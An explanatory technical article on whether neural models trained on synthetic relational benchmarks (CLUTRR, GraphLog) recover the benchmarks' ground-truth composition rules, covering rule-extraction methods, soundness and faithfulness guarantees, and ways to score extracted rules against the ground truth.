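# Do neural relational-reasoning models recover the ground-truth rules of synthetic benchmarks, and how can it be checked?

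## What are ground-truth rules in a relational benchmark?

A relational benchmark is a set of test questions about how things are related, such as who is whose aunt. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a machine-learning model can combine several stated facts to infer an unstated one. In a synthetic benchmark, the makers write a set of logical rules, and a program generates the questions and answers from them. These rules are the benchmark's ground-truth rules.

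A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples. During training, it receives facts, questions and right answers, but not these rules. A network that scores well may have found the rules or something else that happens to work. Researchers can check because the benchmark's makers still have the list of rules. Much of this work uses two benchmarks, CLUTRR and GraphLog.

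### Relations, queries and composition rules

Both benchmarks use relational graphs, which are sets of entities joined by labelled, directed relations. For example, "Brett is the father of Frank" is an arrow from Brett to Frank labelled "father". Each query names two entities, and the task is to predict the relation from one to the other.

Composition rules determine the answers to such queries. A composition rule, written r3 ← (r1, r2), replaces two adjacent relations with one. If r1 holds from u to some entity z, and r2 holds from z to v, then r3 holds from u to v. The pair (r1, r2) is the body of the rule, and r3 is its head.

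An example comes from Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*. In a short story Frank goes to the park with his father Brett, then phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The question is how Brett and Jim are related. Brett is the father of Frank, Frank is the brother of Boyd, and Boyd is the father of Jim, so the path from Brett to Jim reads father, brother, father. Two rules reduce it to a single relation:

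1. father ← (father, brother). The father of someone's brother is that person's father, so Brett is the father of Boyd. The path is now father, father.
2. grandfather ← (father, father). Brett is the grandfather of Jim.

Reducing a path of k relations to a single relation takes k − 1 such steps. More generally, Khalid and Schockaert (2024) state in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* that a relation between two entities follows from the facts and the rules exactly when some path connects the entities and can be reduced to that relation by repeatedly merging neighbouring relations. Solving a query therefore requires finding a suitable path, called the resolution path, and reducing it. Rules with two relations in the body are enough, because a rule with a longer body can be split into such rules by introducing new relation symbols for the intermediate results.

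The order of merging matters. A reasoner that starts at the other end of the story first finds that Frank, the brother of Jim's father, is Jim's uncle. It must then combine this with the fact that Brett is Frank's father. CLUTRR has no rule for an uncle's father, so the reduction gets stuck although the answer exists. Khalid and Schockaert describe a longer chain that goes from a person to the father, then to his father, that man's brother, the brother's daughter, her brother and finally his mother. Merging from the left soon requires the relation "great-cousin", which may never have occurred in training. Merging the last five relations first shows that the mother at the end of the chain is the father's aunt, which makes her the first person's great-aunt.

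These puzzles test reasoning because someone who has met father ← (father, brother) in one problem and grandfather ← (father, father) in another has the rules needed to work out how Brett and Jim are related, even without having seen the two used together. Systematic generalisation means solving harder cases than those in training by recombining the same rules. A model that had only memorised whole paths would fail on new combinations, and both benchmarks are designed to expose this failure.

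### How CLUTRR is built

CLUTRR stands for Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, calls CLUTRR the most popular one for assessing systematicity.

CLUTRR's rule base has 16 gender-neutral rules, printed in an appendix. They include "a child's sibling is a child" and "a child's child is a grandchild", which are the two rules of the example above in CLUTRR's direction of reading. CLUTRR's labels name what the second person is to the first, so its answer for Brett and Jim is "grandson". The gender of the second person decides between "grandson" and "granddaughter". *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) counts 62 rules, which fits the printed list if each rule is written out for the genders of the middle and the last person. Each rule then has four versions, except that "a child's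 spouse is a child-in-law" has only two if sons have wives and daughters have husbands. Of the benchmark's 22 kinship relations, 18 appear as the head of a rule. No rule concludes that someone is a husband, a wife, a brother-in-law or a sister-in-law.

Some of these rules are conventions. Under one rule, the grandparent of a person's child is that person's parent, and under another, the child's uncle or aunt is that person's sibling. Both rules ignore the other parent's side of the family. The makers chose a small deterministic set to avoid ambiguity, and "ground truth" here means the rules they used, even where real families differ.

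Sinha and colleagues use a program that generates each story in four steps. First, it randomly creates a family with marriages and children, and applies the rules repeatedly until the kinship graph also contains relations such as grandparent and aunt. Second, it draws one relation from this graph as the target fact. Third, it works backwards from the target, repeatedly replacing a relation with two relations from which a rule would derive it; "grandson" might become (son, son) and then (son, brother, son). The relations that remain are the facts of the story. Fourth, it turns these facts into text using 6,016 paraphrases written by crowd workers, each covering one, two or three facts, and joins these short pieces to make longer stories.

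In the main experiments, the models trained on stories with two or three relations, or with two, three or four, and were tested on stories with up to ten. The training data left out a tenth of the possible combinations of more than two relations but included every combination of two, so that the models could learn every rule. Crowd workers under time pressure also struggled with long stories, getting fewer than half right at four relations and above, while trained evaluators with unlimited time got all of them right.

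Researchers can give a model either the text or its underlying graph, and the choice changes what a score measures. In the 2019 experiments, a network that received the graph was nearly perfect on withheld combinations of three relations and well ahead of every model that read the text, though its accuracy fell as the stories grew longer. The gap remains seven years later. Mohsenvand's attention layer answers every story of five to ten relations correctly when it receives the graphs. When the input is text, adding the same kind of layer to a 7-billion-parameter language model raises its accuracy from 33.3% to 64.6%, and the best frontier reasoning model in the comparison reaches 73.2%. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in reading the text. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) supports this. It used a language model to extract the facts and a symbolic program to compose them with a table of learned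 rules, and the failures came mainly from the extraction. Graph input therefore makes it easier to study how a model handles rules separately from how well it reads.

### How GraphLog is built

CLUTRR varies the length of its problems but never the rules. *GraphLog* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues) gives this as the reason for building a second benchmark, which consists of 57 artificial worlds, each with its own rules and graphs. All the worlds draw on the same 20 relations, which have names such as r_3 and no meaning outside the benchmark. These arbitrary names also help in testing whether a model has recovered the rules, because a language model may bring knowledge of aunts and grandfathers to CLUTRR from its earlier training, but it cannot know in advance what r_3 followed by r_13 implies in a given world.

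Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Logical Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, describe the construction in detail. The rule generator runs through the possible combinations of three relations and treats each as a candidate rule, subject to two conditions:

- No two rules may have the same body. A pair of relations then never has two different compositions.
- The head of a rule may not appear in its own body. This keeps out cycles. (CLUTRR's rules would fail here, since a sibling's sibling is a sibling.)

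For each accepted rule, the generator also tries to add the inverse, which describes the same situation with all arrows reversed, subject to the same conditions. The resulting set is described as consistent. The first condition guarantees a unique result for every pair of relations. A longer path may not have a unique result, because merging from the left and merging from the right use different rules, and the two conditions don't force both orders to end in the same relation.

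The released benchmark has 76 distinct rules. The generator shuffles the list and slides a window along it to assign 20 rules to each world, so worlds closer together share more rules. Each rule a model misses in a world lowers the share of rules recovered there by five percentage points.

The generator uses each world's 20 rules to build one large graph, the world graph. It takes an edge, looks for a rule whose head is that edge's label, and adds a node and two edges labelled with the relations in the rule's body. For example, if the edge from u to v has the label r3 and the rule is r3 ← (r1, r2), the generator adds a node y, an r1 edge from u to y and an r2 edge from y to v. Each time it uses a rule, it multiplies that rule's chance of selection by 0.8, which makes the other rules more likely to be chosen.

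The training and test cases are small pieces of this world graph. The sampler takes two nodes joined by an edge and collects the walks between them up to a maximum length. Each walk's sequence of relations is called its descriptor. The sampler divides the descriptors into training, validation and test sets before it builds any graphs, so the sequences in the test set are new to the model. It then adds neighbouring nodes around each path as distractors and deletes edges that would create a shortcut between the two ends. Resolution paths are two to ten relations long. According to GraphLog's *Basic Usage*, each data point contains a graph, a source node, a sink node and one relation to predict. World 3 has 189 descriptors, and its training graphs average about 11 nodes and 13 edges.

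The target relation is the one relation that the benchmark records as the right answer. GraphLog's sampler takes it from the label of the world-graph edge between the first and last nodes of the path. The sampler does not derive the label by applying the rules to the path, and the published algorithm has no step that checks the label against them. The paper says that a path will always imply a specific relation between its ends, but this describes what the construction should achieve. *R5* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports test cases in which the recorded label conflicts with the ground-truth rules. CLUTRR starts from the target and builds the path from it, so its label always follows from the path by at least one order of merging. A second relation can also follow. Mohsenvand's layer gets nine short stories wrong, and in all nine the benchmark's own rules derive two different relations.

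### What a known rule set makes possible

Large collections of real facts, such as Freebase or WordNet, also contain regularities that a model can learn. Sinha and colleagues object that these collections are noisy and incomplete and that the rules behind them are often "opaque and implicit". Suppose a model trained on such data yields the rule that people are citizens of the country where they were born. The rule holds for most people but has many exceptions. Where it disagrees with the data, the rule may be wrong, or the data may lack a fact. Because there is no written list of the true rules, nobody can check whether this rule is one of them or count the rules that the model has missed.

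On a synthetic benchmark, researchers can compare the rules extracted from a model with the makers' list to see whether each extracted rule is on it and which listed rules the model never learned. The benchmark's makers also control which combinations of rules occur in training, so a correct answer on a withheld combination cannot come from memory of that combination.

The known rules all have the same narrow form, in which two relations combine to give one. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* criticizes existing benchmarks because they hardly go beyond reasoning along paths. Recovering every rule in GraphLog shows that a model can recover composition rules from clean symbolic graphs, but not that it can recover rules with exceptions or rules that need evidence from several paths at once.

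### Three claims about recovery

The sentence "the model recovered the rules" can make any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model recovers the rules if its answers agree with them. Accuracy on test queries measures this agreement, and accuracy on paths much longer than those in training is a stricter test. Accuracy on short paths alone is weak evidence. In *Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation*, Cagiano, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) turned CLUTRR paths into rows of a table and trained ordinary classifiers on paths of two and three relations. One encoding recorded the relation at each position, while another recorded only the path's length and how often each relation occurred. Classifiers using the positional encoding, which keeps more information, fitted the short paths almost perfectly. On paths of four to ten relations,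 they did worse than classifiers using the counts, because they had come to depend on the first few positions, the only ones filled during training.

A second claim is that rules extracted from the model agree with the ground-truth rules. Mohsenvand's finding that the attention layer learns exactly CLUTRR's 62 rules is an example. The evidence for such a claim is a comparison of two lists of rules, which depends on the extraction procedure as well as on the model. One simple procedure would be to run the model on every path of two relations and record its answers as rules. A classifier with the positional encoding would probably produce a nearly complete list this way, but it would still fail on a path of six relations. The list would accurately describe what the model does with two relations, but it would not show whether the model ever applies one rule to the result of another.

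The strongest claim is that the model applies the rules in its internal computation, for example by merging "father" and "brother" into "father" and then using the result. Evidence for this has to come from inside the network, because even perfect agreement with the rules' answers on a whole test set cannot establish it on its own. A lookup table with one entry for every path of up to ten relations would give the same answers without composing any relations.

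Mohsenvand's layer is a favourable case because its structure resembles a composition rule. It keeps a state for every pair of items (a, b) and updates that state by examining each third item k through the two legs (a, k) and (k, b). On a separate task, a frozen language model reads family statements and the layer chains them to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. Each layer trained on this task amounts to a finite table, and two finite checks on its weights decide whether it is right on inputs of every size. All 23 layers that learned the task passed, and the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the proofs for nine of them. The proofs assume that the family statements contain no cycles, and they take the language model's reading of those statements as given. They still show only agreement of answers, but they show it for every such input, which no finite test set could do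 and no finite lookup table of paths could satisfy. Inspecting the weights in this way is possible because the layer is small and discrete. Most of the networks that researchers have trained on CLUTRR and GraphLog have no such table to inspect.

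## How are rules read out of a trained network?

To compare a trained network with the benchmark's ground-truth rules, a researcher needs a procedure that extracts rules from the network. The simplest procedures translate some of the network's numbers into the nearest readable rule, but don't guarantee that the network follows it. The most demanding ones come with a proof that the extracted rules and the network derive the same facts from every possible graph. Without such a proof, a wrong rule may be an error in the extraction rather than something the network learned.

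### Decoding vectors by similarity

Neural theorem provers are designed to contain rules, but they store each rule as vectors, which are lists of numbers. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) bases them on backward chaining, the proof method of the programming language Prolog. To prove that Abe is Bart's grandfather, a backward chainer looks for a rule with the head "grandfather", such as grandfather ← (father, parent). It then tries to prove the rule's body, which is that Abe is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Bart. The proof is complete if the facts include that Abe is the father of Homer and that Homer is a parent of Bart.

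At every step the program has to match a goal with a fact or with the head of a rule, an operation called unification. In Prolog, the match fails unless the two relation names are identical. A neural theorem prover makes unification "soft" by giving each name a vector and replacing the yes-or-no test with a similarity score. In Rocktäschel and Riedel's experiments, the similarity of two names is e^(−d), where d is the distance between their vectors. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A proof's score is the score of its weakest match, and a query's score is the score of its best proof.

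Suppose the query is whether Abe is Bart's "grandpa", a word that appears in no rule. If the vectors for "grandpa" and "grandfather" are 0.2 apart, their similarity is about 0.82. The two facts match the rule's body exactly and score 1 each, so the whole proof scores 0.82. If the two vectors were 2 apart, the same proof would score 0.14.

Soft unification also lets the network learn rules. The designer supplies a template, r(X, Y) ← s(X, Z), t(Z, Y), in which r, s and t are unknown relations with trainable vectors. Training moves these vectors so that known facts receive high proof scores and randomly sampled unknown facts receive low ones. The researcher then replaces each vector with the known relation whose vector is nearest. If r ends up near "grandfather", s near "father" and t near "parent", the learned rule is grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).

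A neural theorem prover tries every rule on every goal, which is slow when there are many rules. Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) introduced Conditional Theorem Provers (CTPs) to avoid this in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*. In a CTP, a small network called the select module takes the vector of the goal's relation and produces the vectors of a rule suited to that goal, so there is no fixed list of rules to search. On a dataset about relations between nations, the CTP generated two rules per goal, while the earlier prover had to try sixty.

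Minervini and colleagues built three versions of the select module. The linear version multiplies the goal's vector by learned matrices, so the rule vectors it produces can be anywhere in the vector space. The attentive version produces a weighted average of the vectors of known relations. The memory version stores a fixed number of rules as rows of numbers and produces a weighted average of those rows. They designed the memory version to make the rules easier to inspect, since it is hard to find a rule in the parameters of a general mapping.

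On CLUTRR, Minervini and colleagues decoded the generated rules by taking the nearest relation for each vector. The sample they print includes the rules that a child's child is a grandchild, that a partner's child is one's own child, and that a partner's parent is an in-law. These rules are sensible, but rounding each vector to a single relation can hide part of what the model does. Suppose one body vector lies 0.3 from "father" and 0.4 from "uncle". The decoded rule contains "father", but the model applies the rule to both fathers, with a similarity of 0.74, and uncles, with a similarity of 0.67. A correct decoded rule may therefore represent a mixture of a correct rule and an incorrect one.

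Researchers disagree about whether nearest-neighbour decoding counts as rule extraction. Rocktäschel and Riedel present decodable rules as an advantage of their neural theorem provers. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, list these provers among the models that offer no way to extract rules. The objection is fair if an extracted rule must have a stated relation to the model's predictions, because nearest-neighbour decoding doesn't establish one. R5, by Lu and colleagues, avoids this decoding by storing its rules as symbols in a memory.

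### Reading rules from weights

Neural-LP (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) and its successor DRUM (2019) learn a weight for each relation at each step of a path. Multiplying these weights gives a candidate rule's score.

Both models represent each relation as a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for every entity. The table for "father" has a 1 in Brett's row and Frank's column. Multiplying the "father" table by the "brother" table gives, for every pair of people, the number of ways to get from the first to the second along a father edge and then a brother edge. At each step, the models mix all the tables in proportion to the learned weights instead of using just one relation, with separate weights for each relation they might predict. If the final number for a pair of entities exceeds a threshold β, the model predicts the relation.

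DRUM adds up the results of several sub-models, each with its own weights. For a rule with two relations in the body, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, give a score that amounts to

score(r3 ← (r1, r2)) = Σᵢ aᵢ₁(r1) · aᵢ₂(r2),

where aᵢ₁(r1) is the weight of r1 at the first step of sub-model i, and aᵢ₂(r2) is the weight of r2 at its second step, both for predicting r3. The extraction procedure computes this score for every candidate rule and lists the rules that score above a second threshold, γ. DRUM can also follow edges backwards, and it handles shorter rules by filling the unused steps with a relation that links every entity to itself. Neural-LP has only one model, but each of its steps can draw on the result of any earlier step, which also allows rules of different lengths.

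With too few sub-models, a model can score false rules as high as true ones. If a GraphLog world has the rules r9 ← (r1, r2) and r9 ← (r3, r4), a single sub-model can fit both by giving r1 and r3 a weight of 0.5 each at the first step, and r2 and r4 a weight of 0.5 each at the second. Both rules then score 0.25, but so do the false rules r9 ← (r1, r4) and r9 ← (r3, r2), so no threshold separates the true pair from the false pair. With two sub-models, each can hold one rule at full weight, and the false rules score 0. If β is below 0.25, the false rules in the single-sub-model case are part of the model's behaviour, and the extraction correctly lists them.

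### Querying the model

A researcher can also ignore the weights and query the model on graphs that consist of a single two-edge path, one for each ordered pair of relations. The answers form a composition table with n² entries for n relations, so GraphLog's 20 relations require 400 queries and CLUTRR's 22 require 484.

*Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (2015) contains an early test of this kind, on a model that represents each relation as a matrix and each path as a product of matrices. For each of the 676 two-relation paths over 26 relations (counting inverses), it measured how close the path's matrix was to the matrix of a single relation. Training on paths brought the two matrices closer, especially for paths that predicted the single relation more reliably.

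The procedure works on any model that accepts a graph, and it records the model's answers on two-relation paths. A complete table can still be a poor list of rules, because most classifiers have to choose a relation for every pair, even when no rule applies. A GraphLog world has 20 rules with 20 different bodies, so 380 of the 400 pairs have no right answer. Even if such a classifier had learned all 20 rules, only 5% of the entries in its table would be ground-truth rules. The researcher can keep only the confident answers, or only the pairs that occurred in training, but either choice affects the result.

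The table also doesn't cover everything the model may have learned. With 20 relations, testing every rule with three relations in the body takes 8,000 queries, and testing every path of length ten would take about ten trillion. Some models also invent relations as placeholders for intermediate results that have no name in the data, such as "great-cousin", which CLUTRR lacks. The table has no row or column for these relations because the researcher can only ask about relations with names. The classifiers of Cagiano and colleagues suggest that a model can also fill in the table correctly and still fail to apply one rule to the result of another.

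Each entry also describes the model's behaviour on only one tiny graph, and the other people and edges in a real test graph may change the answer. Testing on more graphs reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. For instance, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) trains a shallow decision tree to imitate a simple graph network and turns the tree's branches into rules. It then reports fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the rules give the same answer as the network. High fidelity means the two agree on graphs like the test graph, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree on other graphs.

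### Soundness, completeness and faithfulness

A guarantee for every graph needs an exact definition of agreement. Let D be any finite set of facts. Write T_M(D) for the facts that a model M predicts from D, and T_R(D) for the facts that a rule set R derives from D in one round of rule application. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik define three properties:

- R is sound for M if T_R(D) ⊆ T_M(D) for every D. The model predicts everything that the rules derive.
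- R is complete for M if T_M(D) ⊆ T_R(D) for every D. The rules derive everything that the model predicts.
- R is faithful to M if it is both sound and complete.

These definitions compare the extracted rules with the model's predictions, not with the ground truth. If a model predicts that every man is his own uncle, the corresponding rule is sound for that model. When the list of extracted rules is sound, any false rule on it comes from the model and not from the extraction method. If the list is also complete, nothing is missing from it.

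Tena Cucala and colleagues applied the definitions to Neural-LP's own extraction procedure and proved that the listed rules are always sound if the extraction threshold γ is at least as high as the prediction threshold β. With a lower γ, the list can contain unsound rules. Completeness is harder to guarantee, because some Neural-LP models have no faithful set of ordinary if-then rules for any procedure to extract.

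The model in effect counts the paths that match a rule. For example, a model with β = 0.75 might give the rule r1 ← (r2, r2) a score of 0.5. If a graph contains a single path of two r2 edges, from a through b to d, the model computes 0.5 for the pair (a, d), which is below β, so it predicts nothing. If the graph also has a second such path, from a through c to d, multiplying the tables counts both paths, the result rises to 1.0, and the model predicts r1 from a to d.

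No ordinary rule can reproduce this. If a rule derives the new fact on the larger graph, it also derives that fact on the smaller one, because merging c with b turns the larger graph into the smaller and an ordinary rule cannot require two of its variables to stand for different entities. The model predicts nothing on the smaller graph, so the list of rules is unsound if it includes the rule and incomplete if it leaves it out. Neural-LP also adds up the contributions of different rules, so two rules that each contribute 0.4 can together produce a prediction that neither would produce alone.

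In practice, the extracted rules leave out most of what the models do. Tena Cucala and colleagues set γ equal to β, which gives the longest list of rules that is certain to be sound, and tested it on twelve benchmarks drawn from Freebase, NELL and WordNet, three large collections of real facts. On the Freebase and NELL benchmarks, the extracted rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted. On the WordNet benchmarks, they typically derived between 5% and 30%. Wang and colleagues found that the rules extracted from DRUM derived less than 7% of the facts it predicted.

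These percentages may not carry over to the synthetic benchmarks. In a CLUTRR story that forms a single chain, a two-relation body can match at most once between two given people, so there are never multiple matches to count. GraphLog's graphs contain distractor nodes, which can create additional paths.

### Making extraction faithful

One way to make extraction faithful is to replace every sum in Neural-LP with a maximum, as Tena Cucala and colleagues did. Scores from different paths then no longer add up, and each rule acts independently. For the resulting model, max-Neural-LP, the original extraction procedure with γ = β always produces a faithful list of rules. Max-Neural-LP's predictions were about as accurate as those of Neural-LP.

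Another repair is to make the rules more expressive. Wang and colleagues describe a DRUM model that diagnoses Alice with flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. An ordinary rule cannot express "at least two", but a rule with an inequality can. Its body requires that x has been in contact with z1 and z2, that both have the diagnosis y, and that z1 ≠ z2.

With such rules, Wang and colleagues can extract a faithful list from any DRUM model. The list is finite because, for each rule body with a positive weight, some number of matches is enough to cross the threshold whatever else the graph contains, so higher counts don't require separate rules. But the procedure takes a lot of computation, because it has to consider every combination of match counts over all possible bodies. With GraphLog's 20 relations, each usable forwards or backwards, there are 1,640 bodies of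 one or two relations. Even if each body could only match or not match, there would be 2^1640 combinations.

Wang and colleagues therefore offer alternatives that need less computation. One procedure finds sound rules that account for all the model's predictions on a given dataset, though perhaps not on others. In their experiments this took less than three minutes per dataset. They also define two restricted variants of the model. SMDRUM takes the maximum over paths but still adds up its sub-models, and extracting a faithful list of rules from it also takes a lot of computation. MMDRUM uses maxima throughout, so a faithful list is all the path rules that score above β.

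MMDRUM cannot express a rule that needs two separate connections between the same entities, such as "a person is a citizen of a country if they were born there and live there". This hurt its performance on the WordNet benchmarks. On one of them, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61.8% against DRUM's 75.6%. On a dataset of family relations, MMDRUM scored 93.1% against DRUM's 89.4%. The ten highest-scoring rules that Wang and colleagues extracted from it there are all composition rules, such as uncle ← (brother, uncle) and niece ← (daughter, brother). CLUTRR and GraphLog consist of rules of exactly this form, so the restriction that allows faithful extraction with little computation should reduce performance on them only slightly.

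### Checking rules in monotonic networks

Neural-LP and DRUM are designed to follow paths. Graph neural networks are more general. They keep a vector for each node of a graph and update it at each layer using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. None of their weights corresponds to a particular rule, so a researcher has to propose candidate rules and check each one. If the network is unrestricted, checking a rule on one graph shows little about whether the rule holds on others, because an additional neighbour can lower a score and cancel a prediction.

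Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, restrict the network so that this cannot happen. The weights that multiply the node vectors may not be negative, each node takes the maximum over its neighbours, and the remaining functions never decrease when their inputs increase. Such a network is monotonic: adding facts to the graph never removes a prediction. Merging two entities into one never removes a prediction either, because a maximum does not depend on how many neighbours share the highest value. The check for a candidate rule then has three steps:

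1. Replace each variable in the rule with a different entity.
2. Build a graph that contains only the facts in the rule's body.
3. Run the network on this graph and see whether it predicts the head.

One can check a rule against a monotonic network by running the network on a small graph that contains only the rule's body. If the network predicts the head, the rule is sound for that network on every graph, because any graph in which the body matches contains the same facts, perhaps with some entities merged and other facts added, and neither change can remove the prediction. If the network does not predict the head, the small graph is a counterexample. For a composition rule, the small graph has two edges, and the test is the same query that fills one entry of the composition table.

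Tena Cucala and colleagues also proved that each such network has a faithful, finite set of rules with a certain tree-like shape. Listing all of these rules can take too long, but in the experiments, rules with at most two conditions in the body had nearly the same precision as the full network, and their recall was only 1.6% lower on average.

However, these networks cannot learn the rules of CLUTRR or GraphLog, because they represent a pair of entities only if some fact already links the two. Given an edge from a to b and another from b to c, but no fact linking a and c, the network cannot represent a prediction about a and c. Tena Cucala and colleagues show this for transitivity, r ← (r, r), and the same argument applies to every composition rule.

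#### Scoring functions

Most graph networks that predict new edges avoid this limit with a scoring function, which takes the final vectors of any two nodes and computes a score for each possible relation between them. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extended the soundness check to such models, provided that the scoring function never decreases when the numbers in the two vectors increase. Functions that multiply and add, such as RESCAL and DistMult, satisfy this condition if their parameters are non-negative. Distance-based functions, such as TransE, cannot satisfy it because they subtract one node's vector from the other's.

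The extension also covers networks that add up neighbours' vectors. Merging two neighbours can lower a sum in these networks, so one test graph is no longer enough. The check needs a graph for each way the rule's variables can stand for the same or different entities. A composition rule has three variables, so it needs five graphs: one where all three differ, three where two coincide, and one where all three coincide.

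Composition rules remain a problem even though the model can now predict an edge between a and c. Morris and colleagues proved that, in a monotonic network with maximum aggregation, a composition rule can be sound only if a broader tree-like rule is sound as well. For grandfather ← (father, father), the broader rule could be

grandfather(x, y) ← father(x, z1), father(z2, y).

The two facts no longer share a middle person, so a model with this rule predicts that everyone who is a father is the grandfather of everyone who has a father. This happens because the network computes the vectors of x and y separately, and neither vector records who the middle person was. A test containing only two-step paths would not expose the error, since the ends of each path are always connected.

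Morris and colleagues used datasets to which other researchers had added the consequences of known rules, much as in a synthetic benchmark. On a dataset with rules of the form "r1 implies r2", 60% of the known rules were sound for the model that used RESCAL, as were 17,212 of the 90,508 possible rules with two conditions. In the most extreme case, with a different dataset and scoring function, about 95% of all possible two-condition rules were sound. That model found every true fact in the test, but only 52% of its positive predictions were correct. A model can therefore have many sound rules simply because it predicts that almost everything is true.

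#### Mean aggregation

Many graph networks average over a node's neighbours instead of taking a maximum or a sum. An average can fall when a neighbour is added, even if no weight is negative, so these networks are not monotonic. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that such a network can predict a property exactly when at least half of a node's neighbours have it. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", cannot express this condition, so some of these networks have no faithful set of first-order rules.

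Sound rules may still exist, but they are very simple. Suppose a rule requires a node to have a neighbour with a certain property. Adding thousands of neighbours without the property makes the average over neighbours almost the same as if none had it. The rule is sound only if the network still draws its conclusion in this case, so the neighbour's property cannot matter. Morris and Horrocks prove that, within a large class of monotonic rules, every sound rule follows from sound rules that mention only the node's own properties and the kinds of edges it has. Each of these can be checked with one run on a small graph. For predicting edges, the method leaves only rules such as "if r1 and r2 hold from x to y, then r3 holds from x to y", so composition rules are impossible here too.

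Because of this limit, Morris and Horrocks found an average of only 0.4 sound rules per trained network on a dataset where the network with non-negative weights reached 100% accuracy. Symmetry rules of the form "if r holds from x to y, it also holds from y to x" had contributed facts to this dataset. The network evidently reproduced the symmetry on the test data but would break it on some other graph. The check also revealed errors that did not show in the test scores. On a dataset about universities, one sound rule was that everything is a publication, which the network had learned because publications in that dataset have no incoming edges.

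Non-negative weights make these checks possible, but most networks in use do not have them. Morris and Horrocks note that in experiments with unrestricted networks, those with sum aggregation often provably had no sound rules.

#### Proof against the target

The proofs described so far relate a list of rules to a network, but the rules must still be compared with the ground truth. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) makes the comparison with the ground truth directly. Its networks learned small circuits from examples of relations, including whether one node can be reached from another within six edges. The circuit for this relation combined two relations the system had learned earlier, reachability within two edges and within four. The paper extracted a formula from the circuit and proved that the formula and the target each contain the other. Under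 exact arithmetic, the circuit is therefore correct on every finite graph of the kind considered. The learned formula applied the two shorter relations in the opposite order from the target's definition, so a symbol-by-symbol comparison would have counted it as wrong.

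## How is an extracted rule set scored against the ground truth?

A researcher can score the rules extracted from a model by counting how many also appear on the benchmark's list, by working out which rules on one list follow logically from the other list, or by applying both lists to the same graphs and comparing the facts they derive. These methods can give very different scores. The extracted rules in the table below have a precision of 40% by the first method and can reach 100% by the last.

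| Ground-truth rules | Extracted rules |
|---|---|
| grandparent ← (parent, parent) | grandparent ← (parent, parent) |
| aunt/uncle ← (sibling, parent) | aunt/uncle ← (sibling, parent) |
| great-grandparent ← (grandparent, parent) | great-grandparent ← (parent, parent, parent) |
| great-aunt/uncle ← (aunt/uncle, parent) | great-aunt/uncle ← (sibling, grandparent) |
| | parent ← (grandparent, sibling) |

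Here parent(a, b) means that a is a parent of b, and the other relations read the same way. The last extracted rule is false, because a grandparent of someone's sibling is that person's grandparent too, not their parent. The other four extracted rules hold in real families.

### Counting identical rules

Let G be the set of ground-truth rules and E the set of extracted rules. If only identical rules count as matches, then

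rule recall = |G ∩ E| / |G| and rule precision = |G ∩ E| / |E|,

where |G| is the number of rules in G and G ∩ E contains the rules that are in both sets. In the example, two rules are in both sets, so recall is 2/4 and precision is 2/5.

Recall on its own does not account for false rules. GraphLog's 20 relations allow 8,000 composition rules, and a list of all 8,000 would have 100% recall in every world but only 0.25% precision. Researchers nevertheless often emphasise recall. Lu and colleagues present R5's success at finding rules as a recall rate, and *ANDRE* (2026) reports that its neural rule learner recovered 9 of 14 ground-truth rules from noisy data. To interpret such a figure, a reader also needs to know how many other rules the model produced.

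*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) defines precision differently, as the share of cases matching a rule's body in which the head is also true, and recall as the share of true facts that the rules derive. By this definition, the extracted great-grandparent rule has a precision of 1 in a complete family graph, although it counts as an error if a rule must be identical to a ground-truth rule to be correct.

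Counting identical rules also penalises a model for writing a correct rule differently, especially when the rule uses an invented relation. Suppose a model learns X ← (parent, parent) and great-grandparent ← (X, parent), where X is an invented relation. Neither rule matches the ground-truth list as written, but both match if the researcher reads X as "grandparent". The score therefore depends on whether the researcher translates invented relations before comparing the lists.

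### Partial credit for similar rules

Some measures give partial credit to a rule that resembles a ground-truth rule. Cornelio and Thost (2019), in *RuDaS*, propose such a measure as part of a tool that generates synthetic rules and facts and evaluates rule learners on them. Their R-score compares each ground-truth rule with the extracted rules that have the same head relation. It pairs up the relations of the two rules and renames the variables so that the rules fit as closely as possible. Each pair then has a cost:

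- 0 if the relation and both of its variables agree;
- 1/4 for each variable that differs, if the relation agrees;
- 1 if the relations differ, or if a relation has no partner.

The distance d between two rules is the total cost divided by the number of relations in the longer rule, counting its head. The score is

R-score = 1 − (1/|G|) Σ_{g ∈ G} min_e d(g, e),

where e runs over the extracted rules with the same head relation as g.

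In the example, two ground-truth rules have identical partners, so their distances are 0. The two great-grandparent rules agree on the head and on one "parent" relation. Their remaining differences add up to 2, which is divided by the longer rule's four relations to give a distance of 2/4. The two great-aunt/uncle rules agree only on the head, which gives a distance of 2/3. The R-score is therefore 1 − (0 + 0 + 1/2 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.71.

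The false rule does not lower this score, because the sum runs only over the ground-truth rules. Adding a hundred more false rules would leave the R-score unchanged, or raise it if one of them happened to resemble a ground-truth rule that the model had missed.

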